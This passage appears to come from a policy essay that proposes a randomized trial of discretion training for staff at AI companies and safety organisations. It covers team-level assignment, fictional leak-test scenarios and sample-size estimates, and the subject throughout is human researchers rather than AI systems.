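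Employers can also encourage people to report their own slips by promising not to punish them. A researcher who admits to sending a file to the wrong address is giving the company information it might never have found, and an automatic e-mail to the manager would discourage such reports. That e-mail is reasonable when staff are caught doing something they presumably chose to do, as at the hospital, since the evidence is that warnings work partly because staff fear consequences.

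Measures such as labels and access restrictions can't replace judgment for people who produce new findings. Nobody can label a capability insight before someone recognises it, and restricting access doesn't keep it from the researcher who discovered it. Training matters most for these researchers, but its effect on them has been studied less than its effect on other groups.

### A trial for AI safety staff

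A trial could test whether training improves discretion, but real leaks would be too rare to use as the measure. If 1% of staff leaked something each year and training halved that, researchers would need about 6,250 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, even if they learned of every leak. They would do better to give staff harmless, invented secrets and count how many people reveal them.

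Several AI companies and safety organisations could run a trial together. They would randomly assign whole teams, because colleagues tell one another what they have learned. Half the teams would take a course in which they practise on unfamiliar cases and rehearse refusing a friend. In a separate random draw, half of all the teams would be chosen to get a private message the day after any mistake in a test, saying what had happened and whom to ask next time. A quarter of the teams would therefore get both the course and the messages, and a quarter would get neither. This design can test both on the same people, as long as one doesn't greatly change the effect of the other.

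Over the following year, each participant would face unannounced tests based on fictional projects:

- An unlabelled result turns out to reveal how to make a fictional model much stronger.
- A supposed recruiter or former colleague asks about a confidential project.
- A document shows that a safeguard has failed, and nobody seems to have reported it.
- An outside researcher asks for something that the rules allow staff to share.

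The last two would catch people who stay silent when they should speak. The main outcome would be the share of participants who make at least one serious error in the tests given six months or more after the course. The researchers would define serious errors in advance, and the people scoring the responses would not know which group each participant was in.

Suppose 30% of untrained staff make a serious error and the course reduces this to 20%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 390 people who take the course and 390 who don't. Members of a team tend to behave alike, so with teams of ten and a slight correlation within teams (0.05), each group would need about 565 people. If 15% of participants leave during the year, the trial would need to start with about 1,330 people in total. If only 10% of untrained staff make a serious error and the course reduces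 this to 7%, the trial would need more than four times as many. A pilot with a few dozen teams could show which assumption is closer.

Participants would have to agree in advance to a year of occasional deception. Knowing this might make everyone more careful, even those without training, and hide some of the course's benefit. Staff may also fear that their employer will use the results against them, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers over contacts with outsiders. A university could run the tests, keep individual results from employers, and explain each test to participants at the end. Even then, an actor playing a former colleague can't exert the same pressure as a close friend, so the trial would probably underestimate how often people talk.
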